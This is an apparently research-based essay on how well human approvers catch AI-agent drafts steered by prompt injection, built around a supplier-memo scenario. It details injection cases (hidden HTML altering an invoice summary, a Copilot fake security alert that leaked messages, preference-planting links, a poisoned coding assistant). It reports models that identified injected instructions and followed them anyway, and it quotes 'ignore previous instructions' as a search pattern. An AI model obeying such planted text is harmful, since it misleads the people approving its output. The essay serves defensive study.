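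Experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans or tumors in medical images, mostly show that people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found a large average shift toward not reporting targets (1.8 standard deviations), but no reliable change in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other items. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

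Sarno and Neider's result suggests that email may be worse, with readers becoming less able to tell attacks from genuine messages as well as more reluctant to raise an alarm. This is possibly because people who expect nothing wrong skim, and so pick up fewer clues. There is too little evidence on email to be sure.

The shift in visual search was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Approvers rarely get explicit feedback, which might protect them from this shift, but if a memo steered by an attacker goes out and nothing bad happens that week, they will probably count it as one more good draft.

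Feedback can also help. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people readier to report targets, and the change lasted after targets became rare again. A company that planted test phrases in its agent's drafts could likewise concentrate them in occasional bursts and give approvers feedback. This would mainly lower approvers' threshold for flagging a draft, so they would also raise more false alarms.

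Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which automatic defenses make attacks rarer, and people become worse at catching those that remain. The same could happen as agents get better at resisting injection. Better defenses are still worth having. Suppose they cut the share of steered drafts from 50 in 1,000 to 5, and the approver's hit rate falls from 60% to 30% as a result (all invented figures). The number of steered drafts that get through still drops from 20 to between 3 and 4. But the company would be wrong to assume that its approvers still catch 60%.

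### Training that people click away

After many of HAT-Lab's participants missed real attacks, Li and colleagues recommended training people on simulated ones. Companies have done this with phishing for years, with discouraging results. They commonly send employees fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

In 2025, Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues published a large field trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. In a talk on the research, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, two of the researchers, Dameff and Mirian (2025), concluded that phishing training as organizations now run it is not effective and that people don't spend time on it. They also found that carefully designed emails could fool employees, which suggests that an organization's click rate depends heavily on which email it sends.

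Rozema and Davis (2025) repeated earlier work, this time with 12,511 people at an American financial technology company, and reached the same conclusion in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*. Two disappointing trials in such different workplaces are fairly strong evidence against the usual training programs.

Czybik and colleagues cite three studies in which training helped and three, including the San Diego trial, in which it did little. At their own university, the click rate for a generic password email was 4.1%, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% in two exercises in 2024. Employees may have learned something, but the researchers note that vacations and inactive accounts could also explain the drop.

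Training looks better in controlled experiments. Greco, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Phishing Resilience with AI-Generated Training*, found that participants improved significantly after training in two experiments with 480 people in total. This doesn't necessarily contradict the field trials, because participants in an experiment have agreed to spend time on the material and know that a test is coming, while an employee who has just clicked a fake link can close the page and go back to work. The field trials show that these programs don't change behavior much, but leave open whether people could learn if they paid attention.

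The content of phishing training is also a problem for approvers, because it teaches people to look for unknown senders, odd addresses and unexpected requests, and a steered memo may contain none of these. A rule such as "compare the prices with the original quotes before approving" would be more relevant, and people can follow it without suspecting anything. But approvers could skip that step as easily as they close a training page, and these trials didn't test any rule like it.

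### What an approver loses and gains

The sender may be the most important clue the approver loses. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), 115 students and staff processed emails in a simulated inbox that contained four phishing emails. The one pretending to come from someone they knew fooled 88% of them, compared with 30% for the one asking for credit card details. The emails also differed in other ways, so the sender doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the purchasing officer's memo has a genuine address and comes from an even more trusted source, an agent that the officer set to work and that has probably been reliable so far.

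People also react to visible warning signs, even misleading ones. For *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), researchers counted the features associated with phishing in each email and had people sort them. For each additional feature in a genuine email, the odds that people judged it correctly fell by about 32%. A reader who relies on such signs might distrust an untampered memo because it mentions an urgent deadline, yet accept a calm-sounding memo shaped by an attacker's instructions.

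The third missing clue is an unexpected request. *Categorizing human phishing difficulty* proposes a scale for rating how hard a phishing email is to detect, and notes that people find detection much harder when the email's subject fits their work. It's hard to think of a text that fits the officer's work better than a memo the officer asked for. However, the scale's ratings didn't significantly predict dangerous clicks in *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), a field study across several industries. The story in the email mattered more, and limited offers that readers shouldn't miss led to considerably more dangerous clicks.

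Some habits for spotting phishing still help when a draft contains a link or an account number, because the approver can check the destination, but they help little against a slanted recommendation.

The approving officer also has advantages over the target of a phishing email. Someone who gets an invitation to an unfamiliar conference has little to compare it with, while the officer knows what the company needs and may remember that price was supposed to matter most. The officer can also open the suppliers' quotes. When Heiding and colleagues asked models how to answer suspicious emails, the models recommended verifying the request through a second channel. The quotes serve much the same purpose for the officer. They are more reliable for checking prices and delivery times than for finding the reason behind an odd recommendation, because the instruction that caused it may be invisible in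 the document the officer opens.

Time to read is a less dependable advantage. In Sarno and Neider's third experiment, a heavy load of emails lowered accuracy when half of them were phishing. In a Binghamton University article, a researcher named Jiang similarly reports that detection can "plummet" when people multitask, though short reminders can help. An officer who reads the memo between two meetings has little advantage over someone clearing an inbox.

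The click rates can't be used to estimate how many steered drafts an approver would miss. The laboratory results are a somewhat better guide to how an officer who reads only the memo would do, but they are probably optimistic, because people did poorly even when they were warned and could inspect senders and addresses. Phishing research gives much less guidance about an officer who compares the memo with the quotes, since most phishing emails don't come with source documents that could prove them wrong.

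## Links, code and hidden text inside an approved draft

Besides asking for a favorable memo, the supplier could have used the hidden paragraph to request a payload, such as a link, a new account number for the deposit, or a sentence addressed to the finance department's own AI assistant. A payload is easier to check than a slant because it is a specific item.

Approvers can still miss a malicious link, malicious code or hidden text for three reasons. It may never appear on the screen, it may be visible but impossible to judge as safe or unsafe by looking, or it may look harmless to a person but act as an instruction to the next machine that processes the draft.

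### Text that never appears on the screen

An agent's draft can contain invisible text, as the supplier's email did. This could happen if the agent copies a formatted table from that email into the memo. The officer would then approve text that people can't see but the recipient's software can read.

More often, the hidden text stays in the source and changes what the agent writes. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested this for the security company Forcepoint with a simple email summarizer running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The recipient saw an ordinary 537-character email about an invoice, but the model received 1,009 characters because the email also contained a hidden notice with a different amount and date and an instruction not to mention the notice.

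Gibney ran the clean email and the tampered one through the summarizer ten times each. All ten summaries of the tampered email gave a false date and an amount of €46,200, more than five times the real figure. They also left out a deadline and a person's name that all ten summaries of the clean email included. None mentioned the hidden notice or any conflict between the two amounts.

Someone who read only the summary would have noticed nothing wrong unless they already knew roughly what the invoice should say. If they had opened the email, they would have seen immediately that the amount in the summary was false, because the true one was visible there. The only visible trace of the tampering itself was some extra blank space above the sign-off.

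The test had no human readers, so it doesn't show how many would have opened the email. The attack succeeded in all ten runs, but Gibney had set the model's randomness to zero, so they were close to being one run repeated. Gibney also used one email and one model, and left out all the recommended safeguards. The test is good evidence that a tampered summary can look completely normal, but it provides little evidence of how often such an attack would work on a commercial product.

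Most injected instructions on live websites are also invisible to people. Of the 15,387 that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, about 88% were invisible to someone looking at the page and 236 (1.5%) were visible. The rest had disappeared, or were on pages that no longer loaded, when the researchers checked in January 2026.

Some instructions had more than one aim. The largest group, 8,894, tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage such as random numbers. Another 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 tried to expose automated visitors. Only 13 tried to steal data. The roughly 1,500 aimed at reputations come closest to content steering. They included 1,040 that promoted a product or other content, 502 that demanded positive reviews and 48 that promoted a job candidate. Another 346 tried to put links to a particular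 site into the output, which counts as a payload here.

An approver would catch many of the injections now on the web, since a page of random numbers in a memo is easy to notice. But the survey probably undercounts the injections an approver is most likely to miss, because the researchers searched for nearly 4,000 known phrases and variants, such as "ignore previous instructions". That search would not have matched a paragraph that merely asked an assistant to treat reliability as the deciding criterion.

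Agents sometimes report an injection, but an approver can't assume the sources were clean when an agent reports nothing. In Khodayari and colleagues' trials, commercial models reported injections 25% of the time and small open models 5%. In six cases, a model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway.

### Links, package names and account numbers

If the officer's memo contains a link to a price list, the blue text may not match the address behind it. Pointing at the link usually reveals the address, but the officer has to know how to read it. The end of the name just before the first single slash shows who controls the site. The supplier's name can appear anywhere else in the address even if the supplier has no connection to the site. Some addresses also forward visitors to another site, and reading them correctly doesn't reveal where the link leads. The officer can avoid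 the problem by going to the supplier's website through an address already on file.

Package names pose a similar problem. Programmers install ready-made code by name, and a malicious package's name can differ from a popular one by a single letter or sound like something that ought to exist. Reviewers can't tell from the name what the code does, which may be one reason so few people in HAT-Lab noticed the malicious package. They can learn much more by looking up who publishes the package and how long it has existed.

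An account number is even harder to judge by reading, because the digits don't show whether the account belongs to the supplier. The reader can check it against the number in the company's records, or call the supplier on a phone number that didn't come from the memo or the email.

An assistant can also make a malicious link look more official. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the security company Permiso in March 2026, describes how an attacker could place a false security alert in Microsoft Copilot's email summaries. The attacker added instructions to the end of an ordinary email. When the recipient asked for a summary, Copilot wrote a normal one and added a warning about a sign-in from an unknown device, with a link for securing the account.

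The result depended on where the recipient asked Copilot for a summary. Outlook's "Summarize" button sometimes refused to summarize the email, and the Copilot chat panel in Outlook usually ignored the instructions. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, followed them more readily. Users have little reason to expect this difference within the same assistant. An obvious instruction in a short email triggered Copilot's defenses, while a longer, more natural email sometimes got through.

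In some tests, Copilot also looked up the user's recent Teams messages and put their content into the attacker's link. Anyone who clicked would have sent those messages to the attacker. A reader could hardly tell this from the text of the alert, but OpenAI's automated check for addresses that haven't been seen in public would flag an address containing private messages.

Permiso reported the problem in January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within a week and finished patching in March, which is strong evidence that the attack worked, although Permiso doesn't report how many attempts succeeded. Underhill (2026) notes in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* that the findings don't indicate widespread use by real attackers.

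Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher credited with the discovery, told Underhill that the most interesting finding was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's own window. This is plausible, since people often say the sender made them suspicious of a phishing email, and here the apparent sender is Copilot. But Ahmeti's remark is an informed impression, because Permiso and Forcepoint both tested software, and neither showed a summary to anyone who didn't know about the attack.

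### Sentences written for the next machine

Some payloads are visible and look like something a helpful colleague might include, such as the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found. The address behind such a link contains a prompt for the reader's AI assistant. The prompt includes the promised request for a summary, but also an instruction to favor the company behind the link from then on.

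If the officer's agent copied one of these links into the memo, the officer could test it and get a good summary. The harm would come when someone clicked the link and their assistant later recommended that company for something else. Reading the whole address or checking the assistant's stored memory would expose the extra instruction, but few people do either after a link has worked as expected.

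Website operators use the same approach to catch bots. About 2,500 of the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' survey were for any AI system to include a certain phrase in its response, for example on a form or a sign-up page. Like the phrases ICML planted in papers, this phrase may seem only slightly odd to the person approving the text, but the site's software uses it to identify the response as machine-written. The operator does this to defend the site, but an attacker could use the same method to mark or steer text.

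An ordinary sentence can work this way too. Suppose the memo says, "Reliability should be the deciding criterion when comparing these offers." The head of finance reads this as the officer's opinion and can disagree with it. But if the head of finance asks an AI assistant to compare the offers, the assistant may treat the sentence as an instruction, because models can't reliably tell opinions from instructions. The officer could reread the sentence repeatedly and find nothing wrong, because the risk depends on how the next program uses it. The people who run that program can therefore protect it better than the officer can.

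### Developers given insecure code

Researchers have measured human performance much more thoroughly on code than on links or account numbers, partly because they can establish whether a program contains a particular flaw. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which professional developers used a coding assistant trained to suggest insecure code whenever a request contained certain ordinary words. The experiment tested poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the model's training, rather than injection. But the developers faced much the same problem as an approver, because a trusted tool gave them working code with a deliberate flaw.

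Thirty developers from three companies each wrote three short programs. Ten had a tool that wrote whole blocks of code on request, ten had one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about security. The table shows how many developers in each group had each flaw in their programs.

| Flaw in the finished program | No AI tool | Line completion | Whole blocks |
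|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key that never changes | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Weak form of encryption | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Database query that outsiders can alter | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command that outsiders can extend | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Developers with the block-writing tool, whose task was most like approving a draft, used the poisoned suggestion in 33 of 40 cases. Poisoning made a large difference for the weak encryption and the system command when compared with the group that had no tool. It made no difference for the database query, because nearly everyone in that group made the same mistake unaided.

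In at most three of the other seven cases, someone apparently saw a security problem and fixed it. One developer rejected the tool's code because they weren't sure it would work, and another avoided a flaw by not using the tool for that task. One of the developers who fixed a flaw also tried to replace the unchanging key, but ran into errors, ran short of time and accepted the tool's version, so they probably noticed the problem and still let it through.

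People with the line-completion tool used the poisoned suggestion in only 13 of 40 cases. Most had started by looking for examples on the web, so they already had something else in mind when the suggestion appeared. An officer who asks an agent for a finished memo doesn't have that protection.

Oh and colleagues conclude that security experts were not necessarily better at resisting the attack, but the study had too few experts to support even that with much confidence. There were only four in each group, and some of them didn't know much about encryption. Experts did somewhat better with the block-writing tool, using 11 of 16 poisoned suggestions while other developers used 22 of 24. They did worse with line completion, using 9 of 16 while other developers used 4 of 24. Years of programming experience had no significant effect either.

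The assistant was a small model, now far out of date, but newer studies suggest that developers haven't become much better at this. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), 76 freelance developers wrote code for storing passwords, most of them with a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to give insecure advice. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that these developers often trusted the insecure suggestions and didn't check them properly. Security prompts and written guidelines reduced the use of insecure code.

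Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers and observed coding sessions with an AI assistant. None of the engineers they observed mentioned security in their first request, even those who had just explained the relevant danger in the interview. Nobody had planted any flaws, so the study doesn't measure how often engineers catch them. It does show that people can know about a problem and still not think of it at the right moment. How long the engineers had worked before AI tools arrived didn't reliably predict how well they did.

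In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote code with and without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They knew the researchers would evaluate security, but none produced a fully secure program in either condition. Full security is a demanding standard, and again nobody had planted the flaws. But developers who can't write secure code even when they try are unlikely to notice flaws planted by an attacker.

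Specific instructions seem to help more than general awareness. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* that explicit security instructions could move developers who used AI assistants towards storing passwords securely. The 44 developers in the Copilot study knew only that security mattered, so they still had to work out what to look for.

Experience may help reviewers find some kinds of defects but not others, which would explain why the evidence on it looks contradictory. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who were better at Python fixed more of the silent defects. Those defects broke written requirements, so anyone who understood the code and the requirements could find them. The insecure programs in Oh and colleagues' study did everything the task asked. Finding their flaws takes specific knowledge of security and a reason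 to think about it, and years of writing working code may provide neither.

How often people fix a flaw also depends heavily on its type. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slower reading alone would have helped. Because the range of fix rates is so wide, no single percentage can describe how well people review AI-written code.

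### What software can check

Software is well suited to finding payloads because many of them have a fixed form and can be checked against something definite. A program can list every link in a draft with its real address, follow each one to its destination, look up a package's publisher, and compare an account number with the one on file. It can do this without understanding whether the memo's argument is fair. It also checks the thousandth clean draft the same way as the first, whereas people miss more attacks when attacks are rare.

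Hidden text is also worth filtering out. Gibney recommends giving the model only the text that the user can see, which would have removed both the false invoice notice and the supplier's white paragraph. But stripping only the formatting from a page leaves the hidden words in place and removes the signs that they were hidden. In Khodayari and colleagues' trials, models followed injected instructions in 3.9% of cases when the formatting was stripped and 1.1% when it was intact. Some invisible text is also legitimate, such as image descriptions for blind readers. And an attacker can write the instruction in plain view and count on nobody opening the source.

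Code is harder to check because a flaw may not match any pattern the scanning software checks for. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that CodeQL, a widely used security scanner, found none of 90 flaws in AI-written programs, though a mathematical solver had proved that each flaw existed. When the researchers asked the models that had written the programs to review them for security, the models identified 70 of 89 as vulnerable. This is encouraging for automatic review, but all 89 programs were flawed, so the test didn't measure how often the models would flag sound code.

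A wrong account number is the clearest example of what such checks miss. Many countries use international bank account numbers, which contain two check digits. Software rearranges the number, converts its letters to digits and divides the result by 97, and the remainder has to be 1. This catches nearly all typing errors, but an attacker's account is real, so its number passes. Some banks also compare the payee's name with the name on the account, which helps unless the name in the memo was changed too. If the company has never paid the supplier, it has no number on file, and the software may have only the number in the supplier's email to compare with the memo.

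## Giving the reviewer something to check the draft against

The purchasing officer can compare an account number with the company's records, but no record shows which supplier the memo would have recommended without tampering. The officer could still compare the memo with the quotes, a second draft, another model's criticism, or what the agent usually writes. Each of these adds information that the memo lacks, but most also rely on material the attacker may have written, and they tend to fail for that reason.

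### The source beside the claim

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of helping people check an AI's answers about articles on animal conservation. Each of 162 participants judged 15 answers, about 30% of them wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation, which usually defended the answer.

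| Help | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They imply a sensitivity (d') of 1.8 to 2.0 in all three groups. People apparently told right answers from wrong ones about equally well whatever help they had, and the explanation mainly made them more willing to accept what they saw.

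People shown the paragraphs saved time and still caught most errors, so showing short extracts beside a draft seems a reasonable default. Extracts may work less well for answers that sum up a whole article. On those, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. They were probably also more accurate than people with extracts, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. A supplier recommendation is this kind of answer. Software that picks extracts because they resemble the memo's claims will also tend to show text that supports those claims, such as supplier A's mention of reliability, and leave out supplier B's lower price. A table with the same details for every supplier, including price, would probably be more useful, because the officer could see what the memo omits.

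People also have to look at the source. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), users said they value sources but find checking them laborious, and the paper cites earlier work in which people often didn't open links. Making the evidence easy to reach seems to help. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. But they had come to check claims, unlike an officer with a meeting in ten minutes. Seeing the evidence may also change people's attitudes more than their behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) matched each claim in an AI's answers about research papers with its evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface but didn't rely on it significantly less.

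A visible source can make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, look at an AI's answer with its citations, and then revise their own answer if they wished. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The study did not randomly assign the misleading citations, so the questions that had them may have been harder.

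This is a serious problem when the attacker wrote the source. If supplier A falsely claims in an email that it delivers in two weeks, and the memo repeats the claim, the displayed email will match the memo. Showing the sources can expose a memo that misreports the quotes, like the inflated invoice summary in Gibney's test. It does little to expose a false quote, or a memo that reports a true quote but gives it too much or too little weight.

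### Marking what rests on untrusted material

Software could instead mark the sentences that depend on text from outsiders. Security systems that track the flow of information usually label data as trusted or untrusted, and treat anything derived from both as untrusted. This rule would mark almost every sentence in the supplier memo because they depend on the quotes, so the officer would learn nothing from the marks.

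Marking each sentence with the supplier it came from would be much more informative. If the sentence that makes reliability the deciding criterion rests only on supplier A's email, the officer has good reason to be suspicious. But software can't yet dependably identify the source of a sentence. The usual method is to remove a passage and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the sentence. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether this reveals where a claim came from. Across six models, removing single passages scored between 0.541 and 0.667, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper suggests that removing a passage weakens every possible answer, so it doesn't show why the model chose one over another.

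Wang and colleagues found no production system in their survey that lets users label data as trusted or untrusted. They believe the main barrier is that such labels don't match how people think about their files and messages.

Tracking whole files is easier than tracking sentences, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests people can use the information file tracking produces. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note make the agent copy raw invoice rows into the file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the right auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong.

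Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They used one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 |
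| The same facts, linked, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.8 |

The d' values, calculated here from the published rates, rise from row to row. Reviewers with more information refused more legitimate requests, but they were also better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. The benefit of linking the facts is less certain than the benefit of having them. After adjustment, the linked version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

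In real use, far fewer than half of all requests would be unsafe, and people would probably miss more of the unsafe ones. The linked display also depends on software finding the connection first, and in a separate test the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Most importantly, "summary totals only" is a definite rule, and the raw rows plainly break it. The officer has no such rule for "Recommend the best supplier", so they would still have to make the hard part of the judgment themselves, even with a perfect history of the memo.

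### Running the task again

A company can try to recreate the clean draft by running the task without the suspicious material. *AgentSentry* (2026) does something similar for actions, rerunning an agent's step with the user's request masked, with the outside content sanitized, and with both changes, then comparing what the agent tries to do. If the agent still tries to forward a file when the user's request is masked, the outside content is probably the cause.

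Memos are harder to compare than actions, because two clean drafts of the same memo will differ in wording and sometimes in their conclusions. The bigger obstacle is that the agent can't recommend anyone without the quotes.

One way around this is to have software copy only the price, delivery time and warranty from each quote into a form, then run the task again using only the form. The hidden paragraph can't pass through a field that accepts only a number, though a false number can. The form also leaves out legitimate information, such as a supplier's offer to install the equipment, so a different recommendation wouldn't prove tampering.

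A single rerun is weak evidence. Suppose, as before, that the clean agent recommends supplier A 20% of the time and the steered agent 60% of the time. If the officer flags the memo whenever it recommends A and the rerun doesn't, they flag 48% of steered memos and 16% of clean ones. That 32-point gap is smaller than the 40-point gap from flagging every memo that recommends A, because the rerun adds randomness. Rerunning is more useful when the officer doesn't know how often a clean agent would pick A, but estimating that rate takes several reruns.

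The company could also have the agent rank B and C without supplier A's email. An honest quote from A shouldn't usually affect whether B is better than C. If the agent prefers B for its low price when A's email is missing, but C for its reliability when the email is included, the email may have changed the agent's criterion. This check could expose the supplier's hidden paragraph, but it would miss an instruction that only told the agent to praise A.

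### Comparing many drafts

More drafts raise the total variation limit. With 20 independent drafts, a clean agent recommends supplier A about 4 times on average and a steered agent about 12 times. If the company flags any agent that recommends A at least 8 times, it catches a steered agent about 98% of the time and wrongly flags a clean one about 3% of the time. With a single memo, the best rule caught a steered agent 60% of the time and wrongly flagged a clean one 20% of the time.

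These figures hold only if the steering affects every draft. If only 5 of the 20 drafts are steered, the same rule raises an alarm 21% of the time. A cautious attacker who lifts A's share only from 20% to 30% sets off the alarm 23% of the time, and the company would need almost 300 drafts to restore the original error rates.

The company could produce the 20 drafts by running the same purchase 20 times, so that every run reads the same emails. This largely avoids two problems with using 20 separate purchases, where the poisoned email may have affected only one and supplier A may win more often because it has cut its prices. The company would then run the task another 20 times on the sanitized form to estimate the clean rate. If the agent chose A in 12 of 20 runs with the full emails and 4 of 20 with the figures alone, the officer would have something concrete to investigate. Forty runs take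 time and money, so this makes more sense for a large contract than for office chairs.

Such a comparison detects a change in the recommendation. But a memo that recommends the right supplier and leaves out a penalty clause would pass, unless the company had thought to count penalty clauses.

### A second model as critic

One model can help people criticize another's output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead readers. An approver faces a similar problem, although those readers' job was to find flaws.

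Later trials have examined more closely what happens when the critic is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The results below are for 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence in its verdict.

When raters saw only the search results and quotations the fact-checker had collected, they were right 79.3% of the time on sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. On sentences it had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but when it was wrong, raters were significantly less accurate than those without help. Showing raters two opposing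 arguments neither helped nor hurt their accuracy.

When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practiced raters, the evidence no longer improved accuracy, and the full output with a confidence score lowered it. They conclude that companies would have to keep adapting such aids to their reviewers' skill.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. Seeing a model's two best candidate answers helped people when the model was right, but not meaningfully when it was wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reported more hopeful results for the review of rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than either reviewers or the assistant alone, and caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They checked specific legal requirements one at a time, which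 probably made the assistant's advice easier to verify than a general opinion of a memo would be.

Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection*, asked 295 people to classify four emails and gave 140 of them a chatbot to consult. The researchers deliberately included two emails that the chatbot's model, GPT-3.5, had already misjudged. Overall accuracy was 70.8% with the chatbot and 72.5% without it.

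GPT-3.5 misjudged two emails. It called a genuine Amazon message spam, and only 19.4% of people with the chatbot classified the message correctly, compared with 28.2% of those without it (p = 0.071). This fits the idea that bad advice misleads people, but the difference could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 also judged a spam email offering remote work to be genuine, yet 96.8% of people with the chatbot recognized it as spam, about the same as the 95.5% without it.

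Oddly, 88.6% of the users said they agreed with the chatbot's answers about that email, so most of them must have both agreed with the chatbot and called the email spam. Perhaps the chatbot gave many of them a better verdict than the one the researchers recorded, or people agreed with its general advice and ignored its conclusion. Either way, the study is weak evidence about how people respond to wrong advice, and GPT-3.5 is now far out of date.

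The chatbot changed what people paid attention to. When judging a fake Netflix email, 89.7% of people working alone mentioned the sender's address, compared with only 45.0% of those using the chatbot. More of the chatbot users mentioned the general content. Both groups were 96% accurate on that email, so the shift did no harm there, but it could if the address were the only clue.

An attacker can also try to influence the critic, because a critic that reads supplier A's email reads the hidden paragraph too. Wang and colleagues call this a circular dependency, since the model that guards the agent may be fooled by the same injection. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's partial answer for its coding agent. The model that checks the agent's actions receives the user's messages and the commands, but not the agent's own prose or the documents it has read, so the agent can't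 persuade the checker to approve an action. In tests, the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones.

A critic checking a memo has to read the prose, so it can't be blinded in this way. It could still work without the original emails, using only the officer's request, the memo and the sanitized form. It should probably list specific discrepancies, such as a price that differs from the form, rather than give a verdict. The officer can check a discrepancy in seconds, and the experiments suggest that people rely too much on verdicts.

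### How people approve in practice

These aids only help if reviewers use them, and the figures on everyday approval are not encouraging. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would also accept nearly all of them.

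Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit probably explains the drop, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

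Anthropic was explaining why it had made the automatic checker the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But the gap is so large that more careful users would probably narrow it without closing it. The checker's success is weaker evidence about content steering, because a command that deletes a database is dangerous whoever reads it, while a memo that favors supplier A may be good advice.

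Claude Code's users are much pickier about plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent submits for approval. An officer reading a memo may behave more like these users, since both are judging prose about their own goals. But people presumably reject plans mostly because they want something different, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a plan an attacker had changed.

Some researchers want people to show that they understand a request before they can approve it. Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, a pilot presented at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, compares three kinds of approval in high-school computer science classes. Students either just confirm, predict what the agent's action will do, or answer verification questions that the agent has written. The agent sometimes misbehaves on purpose, for instance by swapping one software package for another or giving a misleading summary.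 The pilot records false alarms as well as catches, and tests whether a compromised agent can use its own questions to mislead people. The published abstract gives no results.

As a prediction step, the purchasing officer could choose a supplier from the table of prices and delivery times before opening the memo. This would leave a record of the officer's own view, which writers working with slanted assistants lacked. It wouldn't fully protect the officer, because the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all recorded an answer first and still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong.

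### Planted test drafts

A company can measure its approvers' hit rate by planting manipulated drafts and counting how many they flag. It takes a clean memo, changes a price or shifts the recommendation, and puts the altered version in an approver's queue. If the approver accepts it, the system holds it back and shows what was wrong. This is possible because the company has the clean draft, which the reviewer of a real attack would not have. The share of clean memos that the approver flags is the false-alarm rate.

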